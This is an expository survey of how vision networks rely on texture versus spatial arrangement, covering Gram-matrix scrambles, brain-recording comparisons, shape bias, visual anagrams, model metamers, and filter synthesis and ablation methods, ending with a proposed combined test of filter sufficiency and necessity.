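Texturised photographs have two possible problems. They can contain whole eyes or wheels if the matched layers respond to large patches of the image. They may also suit VGG better than another network, because the optimiser used VGG's filters to make them. Testing the same images on a network that wasn't used to make them would reveal this second problem.

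In 2022, Jagadeesh and Gardner, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, compared people, brain recordings and networks on feature-matched scrambles. They made the scrambles by matching Gram matrices in VGG-19, and they could control the arrangement by dividing the image into regions and matching each region separately. For a region $r$, the matrix is

$$G_r = \sum_{k\in r} x_k x_k^\top.$$

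The matrices of all the regions add up to the ordinary Gram matrix, so matching every region's matrix also matches the ordinary one, but the reverse is not true. Small regions keep each feature near its original place, while a single region covering the whole image lets features move anywhere.

People had to pick the odd one out from a photograph and scrambled images with similar features. They easily found the photograph when it showed an object. People are much less sensitive to how features are arranged in textures, and in the experiment by de Paolis and colleagues they often confused synthetic textures with the originals.

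To apply the same test to a network, one compares its activations for each pair of images and picks the image whose activations are least similar to the others. This procedure could not reliably pick out the photograph using activations from ImageNet-trained convolutional networks or fMRI responses from category-selective regions of the human visual cortex, which respond more to some categories, such as faces, than to others. Both the activations and the fMRI responses distinguished images of different categories, so noisy measurements alone do not explain the failure.

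A network can do poorly on the odd-one-out test even if its activations distinguish photographs from scrambles, because the test requires the photograph to be further from the scrambles than the scrambles are from each other. Suppose that photographs and scrambles always differ by 1 along one direction of activation space, so a readout that used only that direction would separate them every time. If any two of the images also have a squared distance of about 20 in the other directions, the total squared distance is about 21 between a photograph and a scramble and about 20 between two scrambles. Picking the most distant image is then little better than guessing.

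Jagadeesh and Gardner found something similar in the brain. When they weighted the responses of category-selective cortex separately for each image, the weighted responses were more sensitive to natural arrangement. The cortical responses contained information about arrangement, but it accounted for little of the overall similarity between them. Similarly, large components can hide small ones in a CKA score.

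### Texture in brain recordings

Networks trained to classify photographs are among the best predictors of activity in the visual cortex. The scrambled images suggest that this may be because the networks and the brain are both sensitive to texture, whereas many researchers take it as evidence that the two recognise objects in similar ways.

In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) used activations from five network architectures to predict 57 people's brain responses to photographs. They recorded the responses with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. The activations predicted the responses equally well whether the networks were given the original photographs or texture-synthesised versions of them. If the networks and the EEG signal had also shared information about the arrangement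 of parts, the activations for the originals should have predicted the responses better. However, EEG combines the activity of very many neurons and could miss a code for arrangement that a finer measurement would detect.

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) also attributes the match between networks and the brain to texture. It notes that making networks more accurate at object recognition does not reliably improve their predictions of neural responses. This is hard to explain if the predictions work because networks and brains recognize objects in the same way.

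*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* used new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. Responses in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, grouped the objects more by texture than by shape, about as strongly as in neural networks. But neurons in monkey V4, an earlier area, responded differently to photographs and to scrambled versions with matched texture statistics, even when the scrambling was slight. Late visual areas may therefore give texture a lot of weight while the visual system as a whole still retains information about spatial arrangement.

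People can also get some category information from texture alone. In *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, participants viewed images that matched photographs in the summary statistics of various network layers and chose between two categories. They did better than chance for some categories even with the simplest textures. They also did better with broad categories than specific ones, natural objects than artificial ones, and colour images than greyscale. So a network that classifies some scrambles correctly may be doing something people can do too.

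### Shape against texture

A cue-conflict test uses images whose cues point to different categories, rather than removing a cue as scrambling does. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) used style transfer to make images with the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People chose the category of the shape about 95% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 favoured the texture on 70% to 80% of trials.

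Shape bias is the number of shape decisions, $S$, divided by the total number of shape and texture decisions, $S + T$. It excludes trials on which the network chose another category. A network with 80 shape decisions and 20 texture decisions in 100 trials has a shape bias of 0.8, but so does one with 8 shape decisions, 2 texture decisions and 90 other errors.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, therefore use a version that takes the total number of trials $N$ into account:

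$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{S+T}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{S}{N}}.$$

This gives 0.8 for the first network and 0.25 for the second. But even with the correction, a network can raise its score by getting worse at recognising texture. For example, training might reduce texture decisions from 40 to 10 in 100 trials and leave shape decisions at 40. Ordinary shape bias would then rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and the corrected version from 0.45 to 0.57, although the network would recognise no more shapes than before.

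The texture in these images also covers the background. When Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on a version without the background texture, the networks' shape bias rose substantially. The increase was about as large as that from training on stylised images, in which textures no longer match the object categories. Some decisions that appear to be based on texture may therefore depend on the background rather than the object's surface. However, removing the background texture also makes the object's outline easier to see, which could explain part of the increase.

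Training on stylised images raises a network's shape bias, but the network may not use the whole shape. When Doshi and colleagues estimated which pixels most influenced a ResNet-50 trained this way, they often found small, highly textured fragments.

### Visual anagrams

A visual anagram is a pair of images made from the same pieces in different arrangements, for example a wolf and an elephant. Because the pieces are the same, a network that recognises both images must use information about how the pieces fit together. In an earlier test, Baker and Elder cut black-and-white silhouettes in half, flipped the lower half and rejoined the pieces. Doshi and colleagues point out that this method does not work for symmetrical shapes and that silhouettes can hide subtle differences.

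They made their anagrams with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each step, guided by a text description. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Predict the noise in the current image as if it were a painting of the first animal.
2. Divide the image into a 4 × 4 grid, rearrange the 16 squares, and predict the noise as if the result were a painting of the second animal.
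3. Return the second prediction to the original arrangement and add it to the first.
4. Use the combined prediction to remove some noise.

The final image looks like the first animal, and rearranging its squares makes it look like the second. The team made 72 of these image pairs from nine animal categories. A network's Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs for which it classifies both images correctly.

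Random guessing among nine categories would get both images right in $1/81$ of cases, or 1.2%. A classifier that ignored the order of the squares would score zero, because it would give both images in a pair the same category and always get at least one wrong. Weakening a network's response to texture therefore cannot raise this score by itself, although it can raise shape bias.

The results varied widely across the 86 networks. These are the scores that Doshi and colleagues give for individual ones:

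| Network | Type and training | Both images correct |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | transformer, images with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | transformer, images with captions | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | transformer, images without labels | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer, labelled images | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional, labelled images | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33 | convolutional, sees at most 33 × 33 pixels at a time | 5.5% |
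| BagNet-9 | convolutional, sees at most 9 × 9 pixels at a time | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | convolutional, sees at most 17 × 17 pixels at a time | 1.4% |

Doshi and colleagues also tested people. Participants saw each image for 750 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then chose among the nine animals. The best networks approached the human score.

Accuracy on ordinary photographs does not explain the differences. SigLIP and the supervised ViT-B/16 have similar architectures and similar ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), but SigLIP recognised both images in 56 of the 72 pairs and ViT-B/16 in only 17. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 differ by only five pairs, which could be chance. The team later made 1,440 pairs, and the networks' scores on this larger set had a correlation of 0.99 with their scores on the original set.

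Requiring a network to get both images right makes the gaps look larger. If a network's errors on the two images were independent, its score would be the square of its accuracy on single images. Scores of 77.8% and 16.7% would then correspond to accuracies of 88% and 41%. ResNet-50's score is low, but its 12 correct pairs are far more than the one expected by chance, so it is somewhat sensitive to arrangement.

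A network might solve the anagrams by using the borders between squares, where rearrangement creates new local patterns. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, which average the evidence from small windows of an image. A window can span a border, but a BagNet cannot relate distant parts of the image. They report ImageNet accuracies of 41% to 61% for three BagNets, but all three were close to chance on anagrams. This makes it unlikely that small border patterns are enough, although it does not rule out patterns larger than 33 pixels. The BagNets' ImageNet accuracy also shows that small patches are often enough to classify a photograph, which helps explain why scrambled images can keep their category.

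The parts don't match exactly either. The images are 256 pixels wide, and each square is 64 pixels wide. Before testing, Doshi and colleagues cropped 16 pixels from every side, which removed part of the 12 outer squares. Different squares are on the outside in each arrangement, so the network receives slightly different pieces for the two images. This is unlikely to account for a score of 78%, but resizing the images instead of cropping them would have avoided the problem.

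A more serious problem is that the networks must recognise animals in paintings. The caption-trained networks learned from large collections of web images, which include drawings and paintings, while ImageNet is mostly photographs. A network could fail because the style is unfamiliar, even if it would detect the same arrangement in a photograph. Training data, training objective and model size also vary together across the networks, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which of them makes a network sensitive to arrangement. Reporting how often a network puts both images in the same wrong or half-right category would help distinguish insensitivity to arrangement from general difficulty with the paintings.

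### Where sensitivity to arrangement arises

Comparing activations instead of categories removes some of this uncertainty. Doshi and colleagues used three kinds of image pairs, with 60 pairs of each kind: the same squares showing different animals, different squares showing different animals, and different squares showing the same animal. They measured the cosine similarity of each pair's activations at each layer.

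In ResNet-50, images made of the same squares were the most similar at every layer. Showing the same animal made only a small difference, and only at the end of the network. This agrees with Jagadeesh and Gardner's finding that the features in an image, rather than their arrangement, determine most of the similarity in ImageNet-trained convolutional networks. EVA-CLIP's early layers showed the same pattern, but shortly after the middle of the network, images of the same animal began to grow more similar. By the final layers, sharing the same squares made no difference.

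Across all the networks, those with higher anagram scores gave less weight to shared squares in their last layer ($r = -0.70$) and more to shared category ($r = 0.80$). The correlations were stronger among DINOv2 networks ($r = -0.86$ and $r = 0.94$). These comparisons depend less on how well the network's output layer handles paintings, but an unfamiliar style can still affect the activations.

In a transformer, one can also restrict attention, the process that combines information from different patches. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, one layer at a time. The anagram score fell sharply when patches could receive information only from others at most one or two steps away, with the largest drop in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when patches could receive information only from those further away. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

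Doshi and colleagues conclude that interactions beyond two patches are necessary and sufficient for a high score. The evidence for necessity is good, but the evidence for sufficiency is weaker because the other layers could still use nearby patches. They also blocked distant interactions in many layers at once, which confirmed that the middle layers matter most, but they didn't do the same with nearby interactions. Blocking nearby interactions in every layer would better test whether the distant ones are enough.

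Stylised training, adversarial training (on images altered slightly to cause errors) and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer all increased shape bias, but they increased the anagram score only modestly, if at all. Across all 86 networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other.

The anagram score predicted several other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with robustness to image noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with relying on the foreground object rather than the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32. But networks with more training data may do better on all of these tests, so the correlations do not show that using arrangement causes the other improvements.

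### Model metamers

A model metamer is an image that has nearly the same activation as a photograph for every filter at every position of a chosen layer, which is a much stricter match than a scramble achieves. The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same.

The synthesis works as for textures, but the loss compares activation matrices directly:

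$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|\hat X_l - X_l\|_F^2}{\|X_l\|_F^2}.$$

The numerator has the same form as the content term in style transfer. If the loss is zero, the Gram matrices at layer $l$ also match, since they depend only on the activations. The outputs must match too, because the later layers of an ordinary feedforward network receive only the output of layer $l$. (In a ResNet, the activations must match after the shortcut rejoins the main path.) There is therefore no need to test whether the network assigns an exact metamer to the same category as the original image. How differently a person or another network can respond to the two images remains an open question.

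A layer can produce the same activation for different inputs. A filter with weights $(1,1)$ gives an activation of 4 for pixel values $(3,1)$ and for $(1,3)$. A filter with weights $(1,-1)$ gives zero for both $(1,3)$ and $(1,5)$, because both weighted sums are negative. Later layers usually have fewer activations than the image has pixel values, so the image can change in more ways without affecting them. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, while the last pooling layer of VGG-19 has 25,088 activations. Very small changes to a typical image can therefore be made in at least 125,440 independent directions without changing those activations. The first layer has over three million activations, so its metamers can differ in far fewer ways.

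Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) synthesised metamers for many image and sound networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They asked people to classify the images into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early layers well, but metamers from late layers were often completely unrecognisable, even though the network's activations and category matched those for the original photograph. This happened whether or not the networks were trained with labels.

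A classifier has to discard some differences, such as a dog's position in the picture. If a network discarded only differences that don't matter to people, the metamers of a dog photograph would still look like dogs. An unrecognisable metamer shows that the layer also ignores changes that make the object unrecognisable to people. Typical images with the same activations may still be recognisable, however. The original photograph is one match, and a search that starts from noise tends to find others that look like noise. Penalising unnatural images during the search would give more recognisable results, but it would also hide some of the changes the layer ignores.

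When activations match only approximately, small differences in one layer can grow in later ones. Researchers should therefore check that the network still assigns the same category and that the activations match much more closely than those of unrelated photographs. Otherwise, an unrecognisable image may only be the result of a failed optimisation.

In experiments by Feather and colleagues, adversarial training made networks' metamers more recognisable to people, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. This improvement was not guaranteed, because adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes that should not matter, whereas metamers reveal large changes to which it is not sensitive enough. Feather and colleagues also found that neither a network's resistance to adversarial changes nor its ability to predict brain responses reliably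 predicted how recognisable its metamers were. Metamers therefore reveal a difference between networks and people that both of these common tests can miss.

### Metamers for several networks and for single units

People tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks also recognised them. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences between images that other networks do not, although the classification task does not require it to.

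One can filter out such peculiarities by matching several networks at once, with a loss that adds up the terms for all of them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \frac{\|\hat X^{(m)} - X^{(m)}\|_F^2}{\|X^{(m)}\|_F^2}.$$

A change to the image leaves this loss at zero only if every network is insensitive to it. If people can recognise the combined metamer but not the separate ones, the networks do not all share the insensitivities that made the separate ones unrecognisable. If people cannot recognise the combined metamer either, the networks share some insensitivity that people do not have.

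Adding networks also makes the image more recognisable simply because it imposes more constraints. Matching two layers of 25,088 activations each leaves at least 100,352 free directions, and six such layers have as many activations as the image has pixel values. In principle, six unrelated networks could determine the image almost completely, even if their filters do not resemble human vision. A fair comparison would match a similar number of independent activations from one network.

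Instead of matching a whole layer, one can keep the activation of a single unit fixed and change everything before it as much as possible. If $h(x)$ contains the activations of an earlier layer and $u(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit, the search looks for an image that makes

$$\|h(\hat x) - h(x)\| \ \text{large while keeping}\ |u(\hat x) - u(x)| \ \text{small}.$$

An ordinary metamer search stops once the activations match, however far the image is from the original. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), Tausani, Muratore and colleagues instead look for the image farthest from the original that still produces the same response in a given unit of a convolutional network. Their search method does not need gradients, so it could also work with neurons in a brain.

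Maximising the distance between pixel values mainly altered the image's brightness and contrast, while maximising the distance between activations in middle and late layers mainly altered texture and pose. Images generated from adversarially trained networks were harder for people and other networks to classify when the distance was maximised in deeper layers, whereas those from standard networks were easier. Adversarial training therefore seems to make a network's insensitivity to pixel-level changes more like that of people, but not its insensitivity to changes in deeper layers.

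## Finding the filters behind a classification

A late layer of VGG-19 has 512 filters, but the label the network gives a photograph may depend on only a few of them. Researchers look for these filters by synthesising images from selected activations, ranking filters with a second classifier, or removing filters and checking which categories lose accuracy. These methods support different claims about a filter, and researchers do not always distinguish between them.

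### Active, sufficient or needed

A filter can be active on images of a category, its statistics can be sufficient for the network to assign that category, and the network may need the filter to assign it. An active filter may be neither sufficient nor necessary, and neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other.

For example, suppose a network labels an image "bedroom" when the contributions of its filters add up to more than a threshold. In a typical bedroom photograph, a bed filter and a pillow filter each contribute 3. A wall filter is also strongly active, but its weight is zero, so it contributes nothing. If the threshold is 2, the bed filter or the pillow filter alone is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If the threshold is 5, both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

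The easiest claim to test is that a unit responds to a particular object. *LINE* (2026) uses a generative model to remove the object from a photograph, then measures the unit's activation again. In a ResNet-50, removing a volcano or a steam train brought the associated units' activations close to zero. This shows what the units respond to, but not whether the classifier uses them.

A filter can also be active because something is absent, and *What is Missing?* (2026) finds that most channels encode absences. For example, a filter might output 3 minus the activation of a dog-face filter. It would be active in every photograph without a dog, and looking at the photographs that activate it most would not reveal why.

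### Restricting the Gram loss

The Gram loss can test sufficiency if we apply it only to the filters in question. Let $S$ be a set of $k$ filters in one layer, and let $X_S$ contain their columns of the photograph's activation matrix. The restricted loss compares only the rows and columns of the Gram matrix that belong to $S$:

$$E_S = \frac{1}{4n^2k^2}\,\big\|\hat X_S^\top \hat X_S - X_S^\top X_S\big\|_F^2.$$

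Its gradient has the same form as before for the filters in $S$ and is zero for the others. One then searches for an image as in texture synthesis, looks at what it contains, and runs it through the whole network to get a label.

The filters outside $S$ can have any activations compatible with the match. Suppose the photograph has two positions with activations $(1,0,2)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and $S$ contains the first two filters. An image with activations $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,3)$ has zero restricted loss, although its third filter is active at the second position instead of the first.

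One could also match the products between the chosen filters and all the others. For 20 filters out of 512, this would raise the number of distinct entries from 210 to 10,050, but it would also add information about filters outside the set. For example, if one chosen filter has the same activation $c$ at every position, its row of the Gram matrix contains $c$ times the summed activation of every other filter, so matching that row fixes the average activation of every filter in the layer. Matching the full Gram matrices of earlier layers might make the image look more natural, but it has a similar drawback. The small block is therefore better for testing sufficiency.

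If the network gives the synthetic image the photograph's category, the chosen statistics were enough to produce that classification, at least in combination with whatever the search did to the other filters. As with scrambled photographs, this does not show that the chosen statistics are necessary.

### Inverting one filter at a time

The smallest possible set is a single filter. In *Every Filter Extracts a Specific Texture in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2016) synthesised images for individual filters of VGG-19 by matching activations at each position instead of matching Gram matrices. At each position, they gave the chosen filter the sum of all the layer's activations and set the other filters to zero, so $(2,0,5)$ would become $(7,0,0)$ for the first filter. They then searched for the image whose activations were closest to this target.

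The results shown are for the first five filters in each of five layers, using one photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and one of a riverfront. Each filter produced a different texture, which was the same with both photographs. Textures from later layers had more colours and more intricate structure.

The paper's title is broader than this result, since the examples cover only 25 of VGG-19's 5,504 filters. The target is also far from anything a photograph produces, because one filter is assigned the activation of as many as 512, while filters that normally respond to similar patterns must stay inactive. An exact match may be impossible, in which case the image only approximates the target. Xia and colleagues did not classify the images, so their experiment shows what a filter responds to but does not test whether its activations are sufficient for a label.

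### Deleting the strongest activations

Another approach is to leave some activations out of the match and see what disappears from the image. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with VGG-16 in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*. They synthesised one image from the ordinary Gram matrices and another after ranking each filter's activations over all positions and deleting the strongest. Because every filter stays in the Gram matrix, the experiment compares strong and weak responses rather than important and unimportant filters.

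Without the strongest activations, the images lost much of their structure and looked more like plain texture. Li and colleagues conclude that strong responses encode the parts of objects and weak ones mainly encode texture. Similarly, when they matched activations position by position, the strong responses alone gave the rough layout of the scene without its details, and the weak responses alone gave local texture.

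Deleting strong activations also removes most of what there is to match. If a filter has an activation of 10 at one position and 1 at nine others, its diagonal Gram entry is 109, and deleting the top 10% of its activations removes 100 of that. Any deletion this large might cause some loss of structure. Deleting weaker activations at more positions, with the same sum of squares, would show whether the loss is specific to strong activations. Li and colleagues also made the comparison by eye and did not classify the synthetic images.

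They did test classification on existing images. In AlexNet and VGG-16, they set all but the strongest 10% or 20% of each filter's activations to zero, without retraining. Shape bias on images with conflicting shape and texture rose to at least the level of the best vision transformers in their comparison. They also trained ResNet-18 networks on two sets of ten ImageNet categories, with and without this restriction in one layer, and tested them on ordinary and stylised photographs:

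| Activations passed on | Ordinary, set 1 | Stylised, set 1 | Ordinary, set 2 | Stylised, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| Strongest 20% of each filter | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Strongest activations, replaced by their mean | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

In the last row, the network still receives the positions of the strong activations but not their individual sizes. It did at least as well as the unrestricted network on stylised photographs, so much of the useful information is in the positions, which a Gram matrix mostly discards. The gain may not come from recognising whole shapes, because this kind of restriction barely improved scores on Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams.

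### Optimising towards a category

Instead of matching a photograph, one can train a classifier on Gram matrices and search for an image that it assigns to a chosen category. Lin and Maji (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Texture Representations*, did this with what they call bilinear features, which are the feature Gram matrix divided by the number of positions. They took the square root of each entry, keeping its sign, scaled the result to length 1 and trained a linear classifier on it. For a category $c$, they then looked for the image $x$ that minimises

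$$-\beta\sum_l \log p_l(c\mid x) + \gamma\sum_{u,v}\Big[(x_{u,v+1}-x_{u,v})^2 + (x_{u+1,v}-x_{u,v})^2\Big].$$

Here $p_l(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier for layer $l$ assigns to category $c$. The second sum penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages noise. The experiments used $\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 10^{-6}$ with four layers of VGG-16.

The image for "dotted" showed dots of many colours and sizes. The image for "bookstore" showed racks of books, and the one for "laundromat" showed washing machines at various scales and positions. *Visualizing and Describing Fine-grained Categories as Textures* (2019) extends the method to species of birds, flowers, fungi and butterflies.

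Only the content of such an image is informative, because the search optimised the label directly. The restricted Gram loss avoids this problem because it does not use the label.

Lin and Maji compared four layers rather than removing individual filters. The deepest gave the best accuracy of any single layer on every dataset. On a set of 47 texture attributes, accuracy rose from 42.9% with the earliest layer to 69.9% with the deepest, and to 70.7% with layers combined. But the deepest layer alone did not produce good images. It had discarded most colour information, and the images improved as Lin and Maji added earlier layers. A set of filters can therefore be almost enough to predict the label but not enough to produce a recognisable picture.

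Removing filters from such a classifier would need care, because the effects of removing them one at a time do not add up to the effect of removing them together. Leaving out the square root and scaling, the score for a category is $\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}G_{ij}/n$, where $W$ contains the learned weights. Deleting a filter deletes its row and column, including its products with every other filter. Suppose there are two filters and only their product counts, contributing 2 to the score. Removing either filter lowers the score by 2, so the separate losses add up to 4, but removing both also lowers the score by 2.

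These images describe a separate classifier rather than VGG-16 itself. Lin and Maji also trained a bilinear network from scratch on ImageNet. Its final classifier receives only the full Gram matrix of the last convolutional layer, so by design that matrix is enough to determine the network's output. With mirrored copies as the only extra training images, the network misclassified 38.7% of photographs, compared with 46.4% for a standard network with the same convolutional layers. This is consistent with the high accuracy that Gatys and colleagues got from the Gram matrices of late layers.

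### Ranking filters with a second classifier

In *Building Data-driven Models with Microstructural Images*, Ling, Hutchinson and colleagues (2017) used a second classifier to choose which filters to visualise. They ran electron microscope images of titanium, steel and metal powders through VGG-16 and turned the activations into texture features. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified the images. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether a filter's average activation exceeds some value.

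The forest did about as well with each filter's average activation as with the whole Gram matrix, although a late layer has 512 averages and 262,144 Gram entries. Ling and colleagues therefore ranked the averages by importance. An average ranks high if many of the trees' splits use it and those splits separate the categories well. For each of the top filters, they synthesised an image by starting from noise and adjusting it to increase the filter's average activation.

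The steel images fall into three categories named after their main structure: spheroidite, which has small round particles, pearlite, which has thin layers, and network, which looks like a mesh of cells. Two of the three most important filters produced dotted textures. Their class means fit this:

| Filter, by importance | Mean on spheroidite | Mean on network | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 72 | 0.77 |
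| 2 | 329 | 55 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 33 | 3 | 0.83 |

The last column gives each filter's selectivity, a measure from *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). It is $(a-b)/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the mean activation on a category and $b$ the mean on the others (here, only on network). The third filter has much lower activations than the first two but is the most selective. The scale of a feature does not affect a decision tree, which only compares the feature with a cut-off.

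The means show that these filters are more active on one category than on another, and the ranking shows that the forest uses them. The forest may not need them, though, because another filter might provide the same information. If two filters had identical activations, each would look about half as important as it would alone. Ling and colleagues did not remove the top filters and test the forest again. Their ranking also does not show which filters VGG-16 uses to recognise ordinary objects.

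### Removing filters

Ablation directly tests whether a classification depends on a filter. It removes the filter, or replaces its activations, and measures how the network's output on natural photographs changes. Zhou and colleagues set the weights of one filter at a time to zero in classifiers trained on ImageNet or on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One filter in the last convolutional layer of the scene classifier, an AlexNet, responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy dropped by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points.

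More than half of the filters in that layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one category when deleted. The worst of 365 drops tends to be large even if the deletion is unrelated to the category. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, deleted one of the new directions and rotated back. The worst drops were smaller than those from deleting real filters.

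They then removed filters one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given category. Removing five filters lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average across categories, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets made almost no difference. They seem to have chosen the filters using the same images on which they report accuracy, which would exaggerate the drops somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the gap between chosen and random filters.

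These experiments also show how well a filter's activity predicts which category depends on it most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict, from a filter's selectivity for each category, which category would be harmed most by removing the filter. On networks it had not seen, the model was right for 38% of filters, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 categories. Activity is therefore a useful but unreliable clue.

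*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19 improves accuracy on some categories. For example, a filter that contributes to the "living room" classification can cause errors on bedrooms, and removing it eliminates those errors.

The change in score also depends on what replaces the activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes replacing it with its mean. If a filter has activation $a$, mean activation $\bar a$ and weight $w$ in a category's score, zeroing the activation changes the score by $-wa$, and replacing it with its mean changes the score by $-w(a-\bar a)$. For example, if a filter with a weight of 1 has an average activation of 5 over all photographs and 6 on bedrooms, zeroing lowers the bedroom score by 6 on average, and mean replacement lowers it by 1. The other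 5 points come from the filter's mean activation, which doesn't help distinguish bedrooms from other rooms.

Sufficiency can also be tested on natural photographs by removing all filters except the chosen ones. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) tested a ResNet-50 this way and also by removing only the chosen channels. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders but left other categories largely unaffected. Networks that kept only the channels selected for a category could classify that category accurately and no other. Selecting channels by their contribution to the output identified necessary channels and sufficient channels more reliably than selecting by activation.

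### How both tests can mislead

Correlated filters make a set of filters look more sufficient for a classification than it is. Suppose the bed and pillow filters are always active together, each contributes 3 to the "bedroom" score, and the threshold is 5. An image that matches only the bed filter will probably activate the pillow filter too, because the two respond to similar patterns. Their contributions then add up to 6 and the network classifies the image as "bedroom", although the bed filter alone would not have reached the threshold.

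In ablation, correlated filters have the opposite effect. With a threshold of 2, removing the bed filter changes nothing because the pillow filter still contributes 3. Both filters look unnecessary, but removing them together would lose the category. For this reason it is better to ablate sets than single filters. In the matching test, one can record the activations of the filters outside $S$ or add a penalty on them to the loss:

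$$E_S + \lambda\,\|\hat X_R\|_F^2,$$

where $R$ contains the remaining filters. This is a milder version of the zeros that Xia and colleagues demanded. A large $\lambda$ isolates the chosen filters better but leads to less natural activations.

The effect of removing one filter also depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half of a layer's filters in each training step, information about each category spread over more filters, and removing any single one did much less damage. A small drop in accuracy after removing a filter can therefore mean either that its information is irrelevant or that other filters also carry it.

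Retraining the classifier after ablation tests whether the remaining channels contain enough information for classification. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, removed 90% of the channels in the last layer of a ConvNeXt network and trained a new linear classifier on the rest. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points on four test sets, so the remaining channels evidently contained nearly all the information. The original classifier may still have depended on the removed channels.

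A network may also respond differently to synthetic images than to photographs. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that simple optimisation often produces fine-grained artefacts like those in adversarial examples. In tests of *VITAL* (2025), a ResNet-50 assigned the intended label to over 99% of the images synthesised for its categories, but zero-shot prediction did so for only 58% to 67% of them. Ablation can cause a similar problem inside the network, because it may give later layers a combination of activations they never received during training.

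### A combined test

Recent studies have begun to use visualisation and ablation together. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) uses crops of real photographs to show what connected groups of units respond to, then removes the groups and measures the effect. Shu's study comes closer to combining synthesis with ablation. It propagates each channel's activation back to the pixels to get an image for that channel, then ranks channels by how much of their image's energy lies in a chosen region, which in the main example was the tail of one Birman cat.

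Shu then removed channels in order of this ranking and measured the average probability of "Birman" on all test photographs of the breed. With 70% of the channels removed, the average was 0.61 when the highest-ranked went first, 0.83 in random order and 0.88 when the lowest-ranked went first. So the images helped identify channels that the network needs. But the experiment covers only one breed and one reference photograph, and also ranking by a background region would show whether the tail was important. Shu did not run the network on the channel images, so they do not test sufficiency.

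Putting these methods together with the restricted Gram loss gives a test of both sufficiency and need:

1. Select. Divide the photographs of a category into two groups. Use the first to choose $k$ filters in one layer, for instance by selectivity, by their importance to a second classifier or by relevance scores, which estimate how much each activation contributed to an output.
2. Match. For each photograph in the second group, synthesise several images with the restricted Gram loss, starting from different noise. Check that the loss is close to zero.
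3. Classify. Record how often the original network assigns the photograph's category, and how active the filters outside the set are. Include images made with the layer's full Gram matrix, because if these fail too, the problem lies with the method or the layer.
4. Compare. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with at least 99 random sets of $k$ filters from the same layer, preferably with similar average activations.
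5. Ablate. Replace the chosen filters' activations with their means on the original photographs in the second group. Measure accuracy on this category and on the others, and do the same with the random sets.

The random sets are essential because even filters with random weights can produce convincing textures, as Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found. A network might also tend to classify noisy images as one particular category, and then almost any set would appear sufficient for that category. If the chosen set is no better than random, it has about a 1% chance of beating all 99 random sets.

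*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar control to the input image. It blurs the part of a photograph where a feature is most active and compares the effect with that of blurring a random part of the same photograph. Adding this to step 5 would show whether the image regions that activate the chosen filters also affect the classifier's output.

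The results of steps 4 and 5 can combine in four ways:

| Matched images get the label | Ablation lowers accuracy on the category | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| more often than with random sets | more than with random sets | the set is sufficient, and the network needs it |
| more often than with random sets | no more than with random sets | the set is sufficient, but other filters carry the same information |
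| no more often than with random sets | more than with random sets | the network needs the set together with other filters, or needs its spatial arrangement |
| no more often than with random sets | no more than with random sets | the filters may only be active on the category |

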